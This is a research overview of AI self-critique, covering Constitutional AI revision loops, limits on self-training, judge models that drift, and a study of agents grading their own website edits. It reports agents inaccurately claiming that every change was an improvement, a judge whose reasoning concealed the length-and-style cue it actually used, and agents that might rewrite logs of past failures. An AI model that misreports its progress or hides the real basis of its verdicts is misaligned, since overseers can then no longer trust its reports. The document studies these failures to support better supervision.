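The report itself may be wrong. If a technician ticked the lubrication box without doing the work, the check above will replace a true claim in the draft with a false one that is correctly cited. Only outside evidence, such as an inspection of the bearing, could reveal the mistake.

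Retrieval can also return the wrong passage. A search for the service log might find the entry for a neighbouring pump with a similar name. The quotation would be genuine, so the program would accept it. Requiring the pump's number and the date with each quotation would catch this error, but it would not show when a passage leaves out an important exception on the next page.

A model may also misread the right passage in the same way every time, and hiding the draft doesn't prevent this. Suppose the log dates the last lubrication 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the model reads it as 4 March and concludes that the crew was a month late. A different model might read the date correctly, and a program that knows the log's date format would reliably do so.

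A single careful pass may work as well as rereading, even when rereading works as intended. Shin's rereading protocol did not outperform a single pass, and Tian and colleagues gained little by showing a model an image again.

Whether the gain justifies the extra revisions depends on how many errors there are to fix. With the interpreter, CRITIC improved ChatGPT's accuracy by 1.3 points on SVAMP and 14 points on TabMWP. If each problem took two revisions on average, each additional correct answer would take about 154 revisions on SVAMP and 14 on TabMWP.

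## What follows for training and supervising models with self-critique?

Developers train models on answers that a model has revised, train judge models on their own earlier verdicts, and let agents decide whether a long job is going well. A mistake in self-critique can then carry over into a new model or weeks of work, so it matters what outside information the critique is based on.

### Revised answers as training data

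Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique to write training examples for a less harmful assistant. They began with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Each request went through these steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The software picks one of 16 human-written principles at random and asks the model to critique its answer by that principle.
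3. The software asks for a revision, and the model rewrites the answer.
4. The software puts the revision after the original request, in place of the old answer, and returns to step 2.

The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 requests, then trained a new model on the revisions. They added ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the model useful.

At each revision, the model reads the request, its latest answer, its critique of that answer, the instructions for one principle, and worked examples. It does not see earlier drafts. The loop is open because the model rereads the request each time, and the principles provide a human standard for judging the answer, but the model receives no new facts.

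Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model, which learns from human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made smaller changes. The researchers warn that preference models are less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are uncertain.

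One example shows how uneven the later rounds could be. Someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model offers tips. By the second revision, the answer describes stealing as unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. In its third critique, the model writes that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does. In the fourth, it writes that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final revision no longer mentions the law. One of the 16 principles concerns suitability for children, so drawing a principle at random may have undone an earlier improvement.

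Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate even when the revisions were less harmful. Larger models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but inaccurate critiques don't explain the revisions well.

In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices helped train the preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, it assigned too much probability to its choices. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. With too much of this training, the assistant gave overly harsh answers or added stock reassurances, such as telling users that they were valued.

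### Critique and revision in 2026

Anthropic still uses a constitution to train its Claude models, but says its approach has changed significantly since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced a list of separate principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent form of critique and revision. Claude writes a conversation in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. It then reviews the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt and rewrites the response to fit that section.

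The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these conversations and tested it in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in about 1% of cases after training on the full data, but in 19% when they left out the final rewrite. Removing the rewrite also removed the last reading of the constitution, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from revising and how much from rereading.

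Other methods differ in what they give the critic. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic receives a principle and the answer, but not the user's request. The reviser receives the request, the answer and the critique, but can't check whether the critic misstated the principle because the principle isn't included. The prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by supplying the constitution, the request, the answer and the model's earlier evaluation together. A separate step first determines whether the answer needs revision.

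A model may also judge by the wrong standard. *Reflect* (2026) first ran Self-Refine without adapting its prompts to the paper's constitution, and the feedback sometimes followed principles the model had probably learned in earlier training. The paper reports high performance after rewriting the prompts to refer to the constitution.

Developers have used written principles in other ways. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes methods that score answers against written rubrics, and others that train separate critics on judgements from people or stronger models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents about its intended behaviour before training it on examples of that behaviour.

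### Training a model on its own output

Self-training removes more of the outside information. A model generates data, trains on it and repeats the process, so its weights change from round to round. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that such a loop can't gain information about its target unless something else enters. Let X be the target task, Zₜ the model's weights after round t, and Dₜ the data it generates. These form the chain

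X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁,

and the data processing inequality gives

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

The chain breaks if the training includes new human data, test results or any other outside signal about the task. Even unanswered questions written by people could carry information about the task. Li, Sun and Deng add that sampling and training errors usually make the loss strict, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the inequality.

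#### A judge that rejected nearly everything

Their own example comes from unfinished work on a model that judges whether answers follow a user's wishes. In one version, the judge had to infer the criteria from the conversation, and the researchers trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers after each round until it rejected nearly all of them, though its critiques looked reasonable throughout.

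Because the answers did not change, the decline must have come from the judge. But the paper gives no figures for this case and doesn't describe a comparison with a fixed-criteria judge under the same training. The inequality also doesn't predict that a judge will become stricter, since it is equally consistent with drift towards accepting everything.

A judge can become stricter or more lenient without losing information. Suppose it scores ten answers and accepts the best six, then later gives them the same scores but accepts only the best one. The scores carry as much information as before, and only the cut-off has changed. Only an outside standard could establish which cut-off was right.

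#### What a fixed verifier adds

A verifier is a check on the model's output, such as a program that runs tests. If S is its signal, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The last term is the task information that the verifier supplies and the weights lack. This information makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the formula sets only an upper limit.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt and makes ten independent attempts at each, it will produce at least one correct solution for about 97% of the problems. A program that checks the solutions can then pick out the correct ones for training, so the information about which of the model's solutions to keep comes from the program.

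A verifier can be useful without being perfectly consistent. Li, Sun and Deng had a language model judge 1,000 answers against written rubrics, 16 times each. Only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every rubric item all 16 times, yet the researchers report that training with this judge generalised well. They argue that random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates.

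They also count a frozen judge as an outside signal. This is right if the judge has information the original model lacked. If it is only a frozen copy of that model, it can prevent drift and restore what later versions have lost, but everything in the loop still derives from the original weights, so the loop can't contain more information about the task than those weights did.

#### Better use of what the model knows

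Even a closed loop might improve performance by making the information in the weights more usable. For example, if a model can solve a problem only after a long chain of thought, training it on its own final answers might teach it to solve similar problems without one.

A small amount of outside text can also help a model produce better training data. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude respond to ethical test scenarios, used a model to filter out misconduct, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. This lowered its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training. Claude wrote the responses in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from how the instructions made it reason about its values. However, the training scenarios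 closely resembled the tests, and the improvement was weaker in a broader assessment.

### Agents that grade their own progress

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a draft from July 2026, tests what happens when an agent's work depends on a result it can't see. The agent edited a website to attract more signups. A simulation then calculated how many simulated users signed up, based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear signup button. The researchers isolated the agent from the simulation and checked at the start of every run that the isolation worked.

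The agent made six successive changes in each run. After every change, one of three checks decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version:

- the agent's own report;
- a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the signup count;
- the measured change in signups.

The researchers ran each version three times, and the table gives the averages. The site began with an average of 33.3 signups.

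| Who or what decided | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful changes accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of the changes did not increase signups. Because its verdict never varied, it gave no information about whether a change worked. The stronger model was more selective, but it still approved some changes that did not increase signups and rejected some that did. The record in the last row is perfect because the rule kept a change only if signups rose.

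In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. The agent then added testimonials and other features that sounded persuasive, and signups fell to 98, 97 and 91, but its record listed all six changes as improvements.

In a control task, the stronger model could see what counted as success. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With these requirements visible, the share of the model's accepted changes that did not help fell from 44% to zero. The share was still 50% under the check that used the agent's own reports, because that check accepted the agent's claims without comparing them with the requirements.

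The outside check also worked when the agent learned only whether the check had accepted a change. Average final signups were 110.0, close to the 113.0 when the agent received full figures, so most of the benefit probably came from blocking harmful changes.

#### How far the result goes

The exact differences are uncertain because the study used only one agent model and three runs per version. The researchers also chose how each feature affected the simulated users. They argue that real experiments often find persuasive ideas ineffective, but the agent would have looked better in a simulation where testimonials attracted users.

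The researchers also changed their measure after writing the original plan. The plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if signups stayed exactly the same, and by that definition all three versions would score zero. The revised measure also counts harmful changes, which is more sensible, and the researchers report both results. However, the headline percentages depend on the revision.

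Measured signups are also an incomplete standard. The simulation rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The stronger model's objection, that this would only add unverified users, might well be right on a real website. Real signup figures are delayed and noisy, so a rule that keeps only changes with immediate gains could reject useful work.

The researchers had seen a similar problem in a working web service, where an agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated because its rule rewarded new analysis, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed at zero or flat. After the researchers switched to an outside check, the agent began releasing changes instead of writing more analysis. This is one anonymous case without a control, so the new check may not be the only reason for the change in behavior.

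### What a log of reflections can tell a supervisor

A log of reflections is good evidence of what an agent wrote. If it includes the prompts, a supervisor can also see what the agent had available to read. But the reflections alone don't establish what the source says or why an attempt failed. The household agents' notes about the wrong object and the inaccurate critiques in *Constitutional AI* both show that reflections can be wrong.

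Li, Sun and Deng trained a model to judge solutions in mathematics, logic and programming, and found that its written reasoning hid the cause of its verdicts. By accident, all the correct examples came from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another, which wrote shorter answers. The judge learned to recognise length and style, but its reasoning still read like a careful check of the mathematics. Its training reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test had stopped improving.

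The researchers found the cause by changing the data so that length and style no longer correlated with correctness, after which the judge's accuracy rose again. The paper gives no figures for this case either, but changing a suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour changes is a sound way to test an explanation.

A supervisor can test the explanation an agent gives in a reflection. Suppose an agent writes that it missed the lubrication record because the pump report was too long. The trajectory will show whether it ever opened the service log. If it did, the supervisor can run the task several times each with the full report and a shorter one. If the agent misses the record equally often with both, length is probably not the cause.

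If a judge keeps learning, a supervisor can set aside answers with known verdicts and have the judge grade them after every round. A falling acceptance rate would reveal drift, and comparing the judge's grades with the known verdicts would show whether it was becoming more accurate or only stricter.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* recommends logs that an agent can add to but not overwrite, because it might otherwise rewrite past failures to fit its current account. The study did not test this safeguard separately, but such a log would let a supervisor compare the agent's explanation with what it wrote at the time.
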